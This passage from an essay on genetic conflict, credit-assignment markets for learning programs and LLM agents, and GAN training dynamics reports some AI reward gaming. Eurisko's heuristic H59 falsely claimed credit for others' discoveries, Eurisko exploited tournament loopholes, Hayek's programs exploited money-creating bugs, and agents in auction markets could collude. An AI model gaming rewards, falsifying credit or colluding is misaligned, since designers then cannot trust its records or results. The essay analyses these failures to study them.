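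One of those other chromosomes carries *Nmy* ("Not much yang"), which originated as a copy of *Dox*. The RNA made from *Nmy* folds back on itself, and the cell cuts it into short pieces that match *Dox* RNA and cause its destruction. Males with a working *Nmy* have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters. The suppression is quite specific. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* describes at least three separate sex-ratio drivers in this species, and a suppressor called *Tmy* that does not work against *Dox*.

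Both sides have changed since the conflict began. When selection quickly spreads a new variant, it carries the neighbouring DNA along and leaves unusually little variation around the gene, a pattern known as a *selective sweep*. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence of recent sweeps at both *Dox* and *Nmy*. These sweeps are younger than the genes themselves, and Brockhurst and colleagues read them as later rounds of an escalation. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* reports that the related species *D. mauritiana* also has a working *Nmy*, which suggests that the system arose early, in a common ancestor.

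*The roles of gene duplications in the dynamics of evolutionary conflicts* (Castellanos, Wickramasinghe and Betrán, 2024) suggests that new *Dox*-like genes on the X chromosome and new suppressor genes on other chromosomes probably arose through an arms race. *D. simulans* has 5 *Dox*-like genes and each of its two closest relatives has 12, while more distant species have none.

The sweeps at both genes are consistent with an arms race, but they do not show which change was a response to which. *Gene flow mediates the role of sex chromosome meiotic drive* found that the stretch of the X containing *Dox* had recently passed between *D. simulans* and *D. mauritiana* through interbreeding. A sweep at *Dox* could therefore reflect either the arrival of a variant from the other species or a response to suppression.

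### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh asked why organisms work so well when their genes can benefit by harming each other. He argued that a selfish gene harms nearly all the others, which vastly outnumber it and benefit from suppressing it. He compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority prevails over small groups, or *cabals*.

Scott and West turned this argument into a model. They consider a gene that distorts some trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring, by an amount k. The distortion gets the gene into a fraction (1 + t(k))/2 of the offspring of parents with one copy, but lowers the organism's fitness by c(k). Both t and c increase with k. The gene spreads when

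t(k) × (1 − c(k)) > c(k),

that is, when it gains more offspring through biased inheritance than it loses through the harm to the organism.

A suppressor at an unrelated position in the genome can switch the distorter off. It acts only when the distorter is present, and then costs the organism a fixed amount s. Once the distorter is everywhere, a rare suppressor grows each generation by a factor of

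(1 − s) / (1 − c(k))

relative to the rest of the population. It spreads whenever suppression costs less than the distortion does.

The formula also explains why more harmful distorters face stronger suppression. If suppression lowers fitness by 1%, a suppressor becomes about 4% more common each generation against a distorter that lowers fitness by 5%, and nearly twice as common against one that lowers it by 50%. Suppression doesn't evolve against a distorter that lowers fitness by only 0.5%, because it would do more harm than the distorter. When a suppressor becomes common, the distorter loses its advantage in inheritance, but suppression still reduces its carriers' fitness, so the distorter disappears.

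Distorters also tend to evolve to become stronger, which makes their suppression more likely. A mutant that distorts the trait a little more replaces the existing version if the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. A mild distorter may therefore escape suppression at first but later become strong enough to trigger it.

All of this supposes that a suitable suppressor will appear soon. Scott and West relax the assumption by letting both kinds of gene arise by mutation over long periods. If a fraction θ of the genome would benefit from the distortion, its average size is approximately

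kθu / ((1 − θ)v),

where u and v are the rates at which each gene produces new distorters and new suppressors. They estimate θ at about 0.04 for the human genes that would gain from an excess of daughters. If u and v are equal, the average distortion is then about 4% of what an unsuppressed gene would cause. A larger genome makes no difference, since it produces more of both. With θ at one half the protection vanishes, because the two sides are equally large.

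In Scott and West's model, the harm from a lasting distorter cannot exceed the fitness lost by suppressing it. In one of their examples, suppression reduces fitness by 15%, so the organism could still permanently lose nearly 15% of its fitness to a distorter. Their conclusion that genetic conflict usually has little effect therefore depends on suppression reducing fitness only slightly. They argue that it does, because silencing one gene with small RNAs, as *Nmy* does, should use very little of the cell's resources.

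Evidence from fruit flies fits the model fairly well. Scott and West cite work showing that natural populations of *D. simulans* with stronger sex-ratio distorters also have stronger suppression. They also cite laboratory experiments in which suppressors evolved in the presence of a distorter. Crosses between species can produce heavily skewed sex ratios, because the offspring inherit a distorter without the suppressor that had been hiding its effect.

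### Drivers that persist

Several strong drivers have escaped this fate. House mice carry one called the *t-haplotype*, a large block of chromosome 17. Males with one copy pass it to 90% to 100% of their offspring, yet the share of mice that have it ranges from zero to about 30% across populations. Ab10 occurs in only about 6% of maize lines. The harm these drivers cause in individuals with two copies limits their spread. Mice with two copies of the t-haplotype die or are sterile, depending on the variant, and maize with two copies of Ab10 produces fewer seeds and less viable pollen. Individuals with two copies are scarce while a driver is rare, but they become more common as it spreads, until the harm cancels out the driver's advantage in transmission.

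Neither case directly contradicts Scott and West, who exclude drivers that gain by disabling rival gametes without distorting a trait of the organism. They reason that any harm such a driver does to its carrier also harms the driver, so selection across the whole genome should reduce it. This argument works when the harm is a side effect, but it is less convincing for *wtf* genes, because the driver gains through the lost fertility itself. Every strain that researchers have examined has antidote-only suppressors from the *wtf* family, yet mixed matings still lose much of their fertility.

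A driver in the American populations of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* challenges the model more directly. It distorts the sex ratio, so the model covers it, but Edvalson and Larracuente report that nobody knows of a current suppressor there. This is consistent with the model, since a distorter can thrive until the right mutation arises. The model predicts what usually happens, so a single exception cannot refute it. Exceptions are also hard to count. Presgraves and colleagues warn that the best-known drivers may be unrepresentative because biologists found the conspicuous ones first, and a driver that the rest of the genome has silenced is hard to notice.

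### A stalemate over growth

The majority argument helps least when the opposing sides are about equal in size. Some mammalian genes are *imprinted*, meaning that whether a copy is active depends on which parent it came from. David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, proposed that imprinting reflects a conflict over how much an embryo takes from its mother. Her later offspring may have a different father, so a copy from the present father gains from faster growth even if this leaves less for those siblings. A copy from the mother is equally likely to be in any of them, whoever their father is.

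Two mouse genes fit this proposal closely. *Igf2* makes a growth factor, and in most tissues of the embryo only the father's copy is active. *Igf2r* makes a receptor that removes the growth factor so that it can be broken down, and only the mother's copy is active. In knockout experiments in the 1990s, pups with a disabled paternal *Igf2* weighed about 60% of normal at birth. Pups with a disabled maternal *Igf2r* were roughly 30% heavier than normal and usually died around birth. Disabling both genes prevented the overgrowth and let the pups survive, which indicates that excess growth factor had been killing them.

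These experiments show that the two genes have opposite effects on growth. They don't prove that a conflict between parents produced the arrangement, though Haig's theory explains why one gene is active on the father's copy and the other on the mother's. If he is right, an embryo spends resources on making a growth factor and then on destroying some of it, and its survival depends on both processes continuing to work. Selection can't simply remove *Igf2* as it would a suppressed distorter, because the embryo needs the growth factor to reach a normal size. Neither gene's activity can safely fall on its own, because less receptor would make the pup larger than is best for the mother's copies, and less growth factor would make it smaller than is best for the father's.

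## Learning programs whose rules stole credit, and the markets built to stop them

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built a program called Eurisko to discover new *heuristics*, rules of thumb for finding useful ideas in fields such as number theory, chip design and war games. These heuristics were the program's components, and they could create and rewrite other heuristics. Each had a Worth between 0 and 1000, reflecting how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko chose heuristics with a higher Worth, so a heuristic that raised its own Worth was more likely to be run.

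In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat describes a heuristic called H59 whose Worth quickly climbed to 999. He was excited, but could not at first see what it did so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so received credit for other heuristics' work.

This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard Lenat added. He finally moved a small part of the program to a protected level that the rest could not modify. Another rogue heuristic was a rule that all heuristics created by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first, which ended the problem.

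A protected level that stops a heuristic from putting its name on other heuristics' work doesn't determine how much credit each one deserves when many contributed. Lenat decided part of that by hand. About every 12 hours of running time on the war game, he reviewed the results, deleted the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. When Eurisko's fleet won a national tournament in 1981, he credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%.

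### Rules that earned by being present

In the 1980s the American computer scientist John Holland proposed a way for rules to divide credit among themselves. In his *classifier systems*, each rule pairs a condition with an action and has a strength, which works like money. Rules whose conditions match the current situation bid a fraction of their strength for the right to act, and the winners pay their bids to the rules that set up that situation. Holland called this the *bucket brigade*, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire.

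Suppose rule A opens a door and rule B walks through it to a reward of 10 points. If B has a strength of 10 and bids a tenth of its strength on each run, it first pays A 1 point, collects 10 and ends with 19. On the next run it pays A 1.9. B's strength keeps growing towards 100, where its bid would equal the reward, so A eventually receives almost 10 points each time it opens the door, even though only B collects the reward directly.

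Rules can steal credit when several act at once. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that no single rule then has a clear claim to the reward, so the active rules usually share it. A rule can therefore gain by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm. Suppose four rules share a reward of 100 points and get 25 each. A fifth joins them, and its action reduces the reward to 90, so each now gets 18. The fifth rule has gained 18 points, minus whatever it bid, while the other four have lost 28 between them. A difference reward would have given the fifth rule −10 points instead.

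Bids caused another problem because they determined both which rule acted and how much it paid. A rule makes a profit only if the rules that follow it bid more, on average, than it did. But a person writing rules by hand would tend to give the urgent ones high bids. An emergency rule might then pay 8 points to act and receive only 2 from the routine rule after it, so even a sensible program would run out of points. Classifier systems have rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable.

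### An economy with owners

Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic, then at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, built an artificial economy to correct these faults. They called it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no central planner could collect. Its components are small programs, each with its own money, and the first ones consist of random code.

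Their main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard problem in artificial intelligence. It has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a model to copy, and the other three together contain the same blocks in random order. Hayek can move the top block from one of these three stacks to another. It earns one point for each block in the model if the second stack matches the first when it signals that it has finished, and nothing for partial progress.

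The programs take turns through a series of auctions, which work as follows:

1. Every program simulates its own moves and estimates the value of the position they would lead to. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and makes its moves on the real blocks. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays the outside world.
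3. The winner keeps any reward that its moves earn, and receives the winning bid from the next auction.

A program that becomes rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting money and usually takes a tenth of the copy's profits. A program disappears when its wealth falls below the amount it started with. All programs also pay a small tax on the computing they do.

The auction is a simple form of negotiation. Baum and Durdanovic based its design on two principles. The first is that everything has an owner and all trades are voluntary. The program that wins an auction owns the whole world of blocks until it sells. It can refuse to sell by outbidding every other program, which costs it nothing because it pays the bid to itself. The second is that money is conserved, so whatever one program pays, another receives.

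Baum and Durdanovic argue that these principles align the programs' rewards. Payments between programs cancel out, so the programs' combined wealth can grow only by what the world pays them. If no existing program accepts a loss, a newcomer can therefore profit only by increasing the total reward from the world. This assumes that programs accept only trades that benefit them, which random code doesn't do at first. Baum and Durdanovic expected the assumption to become more accurate over time, since programs that make losing trades run out of money.

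### Three auctions in numbers

In one example, solving a 10-block problem earns 10 points, and the stack under construction has a wrong block near the bottom. A "cleaner" program bids 4 for the right to act and removes the wrong block and those above it. A "stacker" then bids 7 and adds the right blocks. A "closer" then bids 9 and declares the problem finished.

| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit |
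|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 4 to the world | 7 from the stacker | 3 |
| Stacker | 7 to the cleaner | 9 from the closer | 2 |
| Closer | 9 to the stacker | 10 from the world | 1 |

The profits add up to 6, which is the 10 points the world paid minus the 4 it received.

If a vandal outbids the closer with 9.5 and knocks the stack over, nobody will bid more than 4 for the resulting position, so the vandal loses 5.5 points. In a classifier system, it might have earned a share of the reward just for being active at the end.

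The argument has a gap, because a newcomer can profit without improving anything. Suppose a new stacker makes exactly the same moves as the old one but bids 8 for the position, where the old one bid 7. It sells the result for 9 and makes a profit of 1, while the world still pays 10. If the old stacker had been willing to bid up to 9, the newcomer would have needed to produce a better position to make a profit. The principles therefore guarantee improvement only when competition has pushed bids close to the true values. Until then, newcomers can profit by taking other programs' margins, although this one does not reduce the total reward.

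Baum and Durdanovic recorded bids in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. In one solution the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The bids rose as the car got closer to the exit, which suggests that the programs had learned to estimate progress. The program that won the last two auctions slightly overpaid and lost money on this puzzle, but it was making a profit on others.

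### What the economy learned and what broke it

In its best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks in the model stack. Hundreds of programs acted in sequence, and the only reward came at the end. The best of the other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions, never got beyond 8 blocks. Genetic programming, which evolves one complete program instead of paying many small ones, reached only 4 or 5 blocks.

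Both the 200 and the 8 depended on a function that Baum and Durdanovic wrote by hand, which counted the correct blocks at the bottom of the stack. Without it, Hayek still reached about 50 blocks and the neural network 4. The comparison also leaves out planning programs, which are given the goal in advance and search for a solution. One of these had solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes, though in an easier version where every block started on the table.

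Hayek did less well on the Rubik's Cube. It learned to unscramble about half the cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful piece of code was too long for random changes to find. In Rush Hour, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all its runs but never more than nine in a single run. Paying programs correctly helps an economy keep good components but doesn't create them. Baum and Durdanovic tried to address this by letting programs design other programs and earn a share of their profits. These designs did 30% to 50% better than random mutations in a comparable system, but needed so much computing that the economy performed no better overall.

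The control runs are stronger evidence for the two principles because they changed the rules while keeping the problems the same. Some runs broke the conservation of money by giving new programs money from outside, and at other times bugs in the code created money. Each time, the programs quickly learned to exploit the new source and stopped cooperating to solve problems. When the tax on computing instead took money out too fast, the economy collapsed into a population of essentially random programs.

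To break property rights, Baum and Durdanovic drew the winner of each auction at random, giving higher bidders a better chance, as some researchers had recommended for classifier systems. With this change, Hayek never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on the Rubik's Cube. This may be because a program could now profit without doing anything. Suppose one program bids 9 and another, which does nothing, bids 1. If their chances are proportional to their bids, the idle program wins one auction in ten. It pays 1 for the world, leaves it unchanged and will probably sell it for 9. If the highest bidder always won, the idle program would never own anything.

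The designers ran these tests themselves, on a few puzzles that suit a market because one program can act at a time. Baum and Durdanovic nonetheless suggest that many problems in natural ecologies also come from missing property rights or money that isn't conserved. The killer genes of fission yeast fit this idea, since a gene can destroy its rivals' spores without compensating them for the damage.

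### An equilibrium for honest bidders

Hayek worked in practice, but nobody had proved that components learning to bid for their own profit could also do what was best for the whole. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this type for a different auction, the *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

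Under this rule, a component in a single auction does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. Suppose the item is worth 8. If the highest rival bid is 6, any bid above 6 wins the item for 6, so the component gains nothing by bidding less than 8 and might lose the item. If the highest rival bid is 9, the component can win only by bidding more than 9, and it would then pay 9 for something worth 8.

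Chang and colleagues define a component's value at a given moment as the total reward the system can expect if that component acts now and the system makes the best possible choices afterwards. If every component bids this amount, the highest bidder is the one that ought to act. But the components don't know these values in advance, so Chang and colleagues replaced them with resale prices, as in Hayek. The winner's profit is

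r + γb′ − p,

where r is the reward for its action, b′ is the highest bid in the next auction, p is the second-highest bid in the current one, and γ is a discount on later payments.

A component's best bid depends on what others will bid later, so bidding its true value is no longer guaranteed to be best. Chang and colleagues prove that every component bidding its true value is still an equilibrium. If the task has a fixed maximum length, this is also the only equilibrium that remains after repeatedly ruling out bids that can never do better than some alternative. The proof doesn't show that components that start with poor bids will learn good ones.

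This auction can also create money. If the two highest bids are 9 and 7, the buyer pays 7 but the seller receives 9, which adds 2 points to the system. Hayek's control runs showed how badly that can end. To prevent it, Chang and colleagues include two copies of every component, an arrangement they call the *cloned Vickrey society*. The two copies value everything equally, so the two highest bids are both 9, and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives.

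### Too much competition and too little

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that exact copies also eliminate profit. If two copies each bid 9 for something worth 9, the winner gains nothing. A company that owned one would have no reason to enter the market, let alone supply the second copy. This objection matters less when a single designer owns all the components and can copy them freely, but Gemp and colleagues want a market in which independent language-model agents sell their services.

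These markets can also fail when there is too little competition. Gemp and colleagues simulated a market where each agent translated between one pair of languages and paid a small cost for each translation. A text often had to pass through several languages before any agent earned the final reward of a dollar. With only one agent for each pair, some texts had only one useful buyer. In an auction where the winner paid its own bid, that buyer learned to offer almost nothing. The agent selling to it could no longer cover its costs and went bankrupt, which left the agent before it with fewer buyers. The failure spread backwards until the whole market collapsed.

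A Vickrey auction avoided the collapse only with a subsidy, which at one point reached 88 cents for a single sale. The market recovered without subsidies when several agents with slightly different costs competed for each language pair. Texts then went from French to Korean through Spanish and English for 4 cents, avoiding a direct French–English step that cost 50 cents. Gemp and colleagues tested four bidding methods, of which only two succeeded with two competitors per pair, but all succeeded with four competitors.

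They also tried the market on tasks for real language models. In one, agents with access to different collections of documents competed to supply evidence to a "sales agent" that wrote the final answer. The market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks, against 48.4% for a single agent using the same model. A single agent using a larger model succeeded on 78.8% but cost about ten times as much as the market.

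This success depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, the success rate was only 40.0%. Gemp and colleagues say this happened because their version of PPO judged each bid by comparing its profit with the agent's recent average. Suppose an agent has been earning 3 cents a sale but must now bid more to beat stronger competition, and so earns only 1 cent. That is below its average, so the winning bid counts as a failure, and the agent learns to bid less and then loses the sale. The better method learned separately what a position was worth and how far below that value to bid. It raised its bids after losing an auction and lowered them after winning.

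The market did not improve results on every task. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, it succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a single agent, but cost about eight times as much. Most of that was spent on a central language model that rated each agent's relevance before the bidding. These markets are therefore less decentralised than they sound, and the ratings may account for some of the improvement on the evidence task.

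In another experiment, agents competed to write, check and improve answers to olympiad mathematics problems. A "submitter" bid against them to hand in the current answer, so the auction also decided when to stop checking and revising. The auction system answered 74.8% of problems correctly, compared with 72.6% when a language model was told to make these decisions itself. It made slightly more revisions, 0.28 per problem against 0.24. PPO worked well enough here, so its failure on the evidence task doesn't mean it would fail in every market.

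### Markets in which agents don't learn to bid

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of learning to bid by fixing each agent's bid when it enters the market. The agents all use the same language model but have different instructions for when to offer to act and what to do. The highest bidder among those offering acts next and pays the previous winner. The agent that acts last receives the reward for the task. As in Hayek, successful agents produce modified copies and bankrupt ones disappear. The system may also replace a failed agent with a version intended to correct its mistakes.

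A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor the first time it can act, so the system is sure to try it at least once. Suppose a position is worth 8 points and the current winner always bids 5. That agent earns 3 points each time and grows rich, so the system is likely to copy it. The copy bids 5.1 and takes its place, and further copies push the winning bid higher. An agent that bids 8.1 loses points each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids end up close to the true value if conditions stay stable and good new agents keep arriving. They also tried letting language models choose the bids, but the fixed bids worked best.

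The agents started with deliberate handicaps. On a set of mathematics problems, each could write only short passages, and together they initially solved 15.9%. On a financial research task, each could use only one of four tools. The table compares the trained markets with a single agent without these restrictions, and shows what happened when Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Task and system | Mean score (%) | Best run (%) |
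|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: single agent | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Mathematics: full market | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| Finance: single agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Finance: full market | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Finance: no auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Finance: no copies of successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Finance: no corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Qi and colleagues emphasise that training raised the mathematics score from 15.9% to 57.0%, but 57.0% comes from the best run. Someone who trained one market should expect a score closer to the mean of 43.9%. That is still a large improvement for such restricted agents, but it is 8 points below the unrestricted single agent, so it doesn't support the claim that the market beats that agent at mathematics. In finance, even the market's mean score is higher than the single agent's, which supports the claim for that task.

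The finance results also suggest that most of the benefit may have come from repeatedly rewriting instructions that didn't work, rather than from the auctions. Removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered the mean by 26.5 points, while removing the auctions lowered it by 4.5. The market still had a role in the rewriting, because an agent's wealth helped determine which instructions to copy and which to change.

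Economy of Minds controls its money supply less strictly than Hayek did. Hayek's programs paid for their offspring out of their own money, but the published rules of Economy of Minds give newcomers starting wealth without charging a parent. They also charge every agent a regular rent, which removes money from circulation. On the mathematics problems, multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean score from 43.9% to 41.8%. Making the rewards five times smaller lowered it to 39.0%, and making them four times larger lowered it to 40.9%. None of these changes caused the kind of collapse that Baum and Durdanovic saw.

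When Qi and colleagues added an agent with every tool to the finance task, it multiplied briefly but then fell back to a single agent, while the specialists continued to spread. They found that the generalist accumulated broad instructions for many situations, whereas the specialists developed more precise rules for a few.

### What prices leave out

An auction charges a component for damage only if the damage lowers the price of what it sells. Suppose a research agent copies a customer's private records into its notes. If the next agent finds the notes just as useful, it will bid as much as before, and the first agent will lose nothing. Designers can add a charge for such harm, as Baum and Durdanovic did with their tax on computing, but they first have to notice the harm and decide how much to charge.

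Markets also reproduce any fault in the external reward. Eurisko's success at war games came largely from loopholes. In the 1981 tournament, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament, and he acknowledged that most of the findings had little to do with real naval warfare. A market that rewarded victories in the same game would have rewarded any component that discovered the trick.

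The market's own accounts need protection too. H59 could write its name on other heuristics' discoveries because Eurisko's rules had access to the records. Hayek's programs could do little more than look at blocks, move them and declare themselves finished, yet they still exploited bugs that created money. Agents that can write and run code would have many more ways to look for such bugs.

Collusion is harder to deal with because it doesn't require breaking any rule. Suppose two agents could each turn a position into one that sells for 9 points. Competition between them should raise the price of the original position to nearly 9, but if one agrees not to bid, the other can buy it for 1 and they can share a profit of 8. The agent that sold the position gets 1 point for work worth almost 9, and may go bankrupt as the translators did. The partners could eventually lose their supply if their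 sellers go bankrupt, but they make money on every trade until then.

Bankruptcy may not remove such a group. Qi and colleagues point out that payments among its members cancel out, so it can survive as long as its trades with everyone else don't lose money overall. They add that it may become a monopoly. The result for cloned Vickrey societies doesn't rule out collusion, because components in equilibrium may still gain by changing their behaviour together. Two copies that compete honestly make no profit, so they have an incentive to stop competing. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

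All of these markets also sell the entire task to one component at a time. Gemp and colleagues list this as a limitation because it prevents agents from working in parallel. If two components change the same thing at once, it is unclear which one produced the result, and the designer again has to decide how to divide a shared reward. Some designers use bargaining rules instead when a system's parts must act simultaneously, as the controllers in a mobile network must.

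## Neural networks trained as opponents: GANs and hide-and-seek

Baum and Durdanovic designed Hayek's auctions to stop programs from profiting at each other's expense, but some other machine-learning methods reward one component for another's failures. The best-known example is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a way to produce new data that resemble a set of examples, such as photographs of faces.

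A GAN consists of two neural networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police, who push each other to improve until nobody can tell the fakes from real money.

Both networks train on the same quantity,

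V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image)),

where D is the discriminator's estimate. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. This is a *minimax* objective, because the generator minimises the maximum that the discriminator can reach. A discriminator that gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1 achieves a V of about −0.21. One that can't tell them apart and always answers 0.5 gets about −1.39.

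For any given generator, the best discriminator gives each image the probability

p(real) / (p(real) + p(generated)),

where the two terms are how often that image occurs among the real images and among the generated ones. An image that is three times as common among the real ones gets 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the best answer is always 0.5 and V is −1.39, the lowest value to which any generator can hold it. The networks are then in equilibrium, and the global objective, realistic images, is also at its best. The rewards are not aligned along the way, since a discriminator that gets better at spotting fakes has not improved any image. The method depends on where the contest ends, so it matters whether training gets there.

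Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the distribution of the generator's outputs converges to that of the training data if the networks can represent any function and the discriminator reaches its best answer before each small change to the generator. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator only once for each generator update. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that ordinary reasoning about optimisation fails here because each network's score depends on settings that only the other network can change.

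### Two players that circle the answer

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to two numbers, θ and ψ. Every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs θ. The discriminator gives a data point x the score ψx, where a higher score means that x looks more like a fake. In the simplest version, the generator tries to lower θψ, the score of its own output, and the discriminator tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

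Suppose both players take gradient steps of size h at the same time. The slope of θψ is ψ for the generator and θ for the discriminator, so

new θ = θ − hψ, and new ψ = ψ + hθ.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²),

because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) at every step. With h = 0.1 that is only 0.5% a step, but it adds up to about 145-fold after 1,000 steps. Each player has followed its own gradient correctly the whole time.

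If θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0, the discriminator raises ψ because positive numbers are fakes. This pushes the generator down towards 0. But ψ is near its largest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots into negative numbers and the discriminator has to start lowering ψ. One lap around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from it than it began.

Smaller steps slow the drift without reversing it. With h = 0.01, the players need 10,000 steps to go round as many times as they did in 1,000 steps before, and the distance still grows by about 65%. Infinitely small steps would trace a perfect circle. If the players take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, they go round in closed loops and never settle.

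The original GAN objective halves the slopes near the equilibrium, which slows the growth but does not stop it. Mescheder and colleagues note that the instability arises only when the real data fill a thin slice of the space of possible data. They think this is typical of photographs, since almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. Earlier researchers had proved that training converges for data that spread out more evenly, if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

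The cause of the circling is that nothing makes the discriminator flatten its scores when the generator gets the data right. Mescheder and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of γψ²/2 from its objective, where γ sets the penalty's strength. Its update becomes

new ψ = ψ + h(θ − γψ).

With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, players that start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0 are, after 100 steps, less than 1% as far from the equilibrium as when they started. At γ = 2, they no longer circle it. A much stronger penalty slows convergence because it keeps the discriminator's slope so small that the generator hardly moves. At γ = 10, the players approach the equilibrium about ten times more slowly than at γ = 2.

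In a full-sized GAN, the penalty applies to how steeply the discriminator's output changes with small changes to the image. Mescheder and colleagues define two versions of it, R₁, which measures this steepness on real images, and R₂, which measures it on generated images. They prove that training converges with either one, provided it starts close enough to an equilibrium.

### Rolling downhill and going round

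*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives a general way to tell which games circle. Each player has a loss, a quantity it tries to lower, and the method looks at how the slope of each player's loss changes when any player moves. The table shows these changes for the game with the penalty, in which the generator's loss is θψ and the discriminator's is −θψ + γψ²/2.

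| | When θ rises by 1 | When ψ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's slope changes by | 0 | 1 |
| Discriminator's slope changes by | −1 | γ |

Any square table of this type is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. If only the symmetric part is present, the game is a potential game, so all the players are in effect descending the same hill. If only the antisymmetric part is present, the players circle the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a *Hamiltonian game*, after the equations physicists use for orbits. Such a game conserves a quantity, much as an orbiting planet conserves energy. In the θψ game, that quantity is (θ² + ψ²)/2. Infinitely small steps leave it unchanged, so they never bring the players closer to the equilibrium.

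Here 1 and −1 form the rotating part, and γ is the potential part. The penalty works by adding a downhill slope to a game that had none.

Two components circle when each has to respond to the other and their responses pull in opposite directions. Opposed rewards alone are not enough. In another of their examples, one player changes x to lower x² + y² and the other changes y to raise it. One player's gain is always the other's loss, yet x goes to 0 and y grows without limit, because neither player's best move depends on what the other does.

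Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a correction to each player's step, computed from the rotating part. In the θψ game, it points directly at the equilibrium. On a small GAN where simultaneous gradient steps failed completely, the corrected steps converged quickly. The calculation needs information about both players' losses, which is available when one designer trains both networks but would be hard for firms or genes to get.

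### When one network gets ahead

GANs also depend on the networks staying roughly matched, so they are not robust to relative scale in Garrabrant's sense. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the generator then learns very little, because small improvements barely change log(1 − D). If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, a small change in its underlying score changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times as much, but changes log D by 0.99 times as much. The team therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which keeps the same equilibrium and makes the signal 99 times stronger in this case.

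If the generator gets too far ahead of the discriminator, it may produce only a few kinds of image, a failure now known as *mode collapse*. Suppose the real photographs are half cats and half dogs, and the discriminator is worse at spotting fake cats. A generator that produces only cats will do well until the discriminator learns to spot them, and it may then switch to producing only dogs. Goodfellow and colleagues warned about this in 2014 and advised against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator.

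For years, GAN designers relied on tricks to avoid such failures. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that a better objective makes the tricks unnecessary. Their system, R3GAN, trains the discriminator to judge how real a generated image looks compared with a particular real one. Under the original objective, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. Comparing pairs in effect draws a boundary near every real image, so the generator does worse if it leaves out any kind of image. This makes the generator's reward relative, but the generator can't gain by sabotage because it can't make the real images worse.

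Huang and colleagues tested the objectives on images made from three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of these the generator learned to produce.

| Objective | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Training diverged | 693 |
| Paired comparison | Training diverged | 1,000 |

Training diverged with the penalty on real images (R₁) alone, even though in theory this penalty is sufficient near an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues point out that training begins far from one. A powerful discriminator can then be flat around the real images and very steep around the generated ones, which is where the generator gets its signal. Penalties between 0.1 and 100 times the usual unit all failed. But Mescheder and colleagues successfully trained large image generators with R₁ alone.

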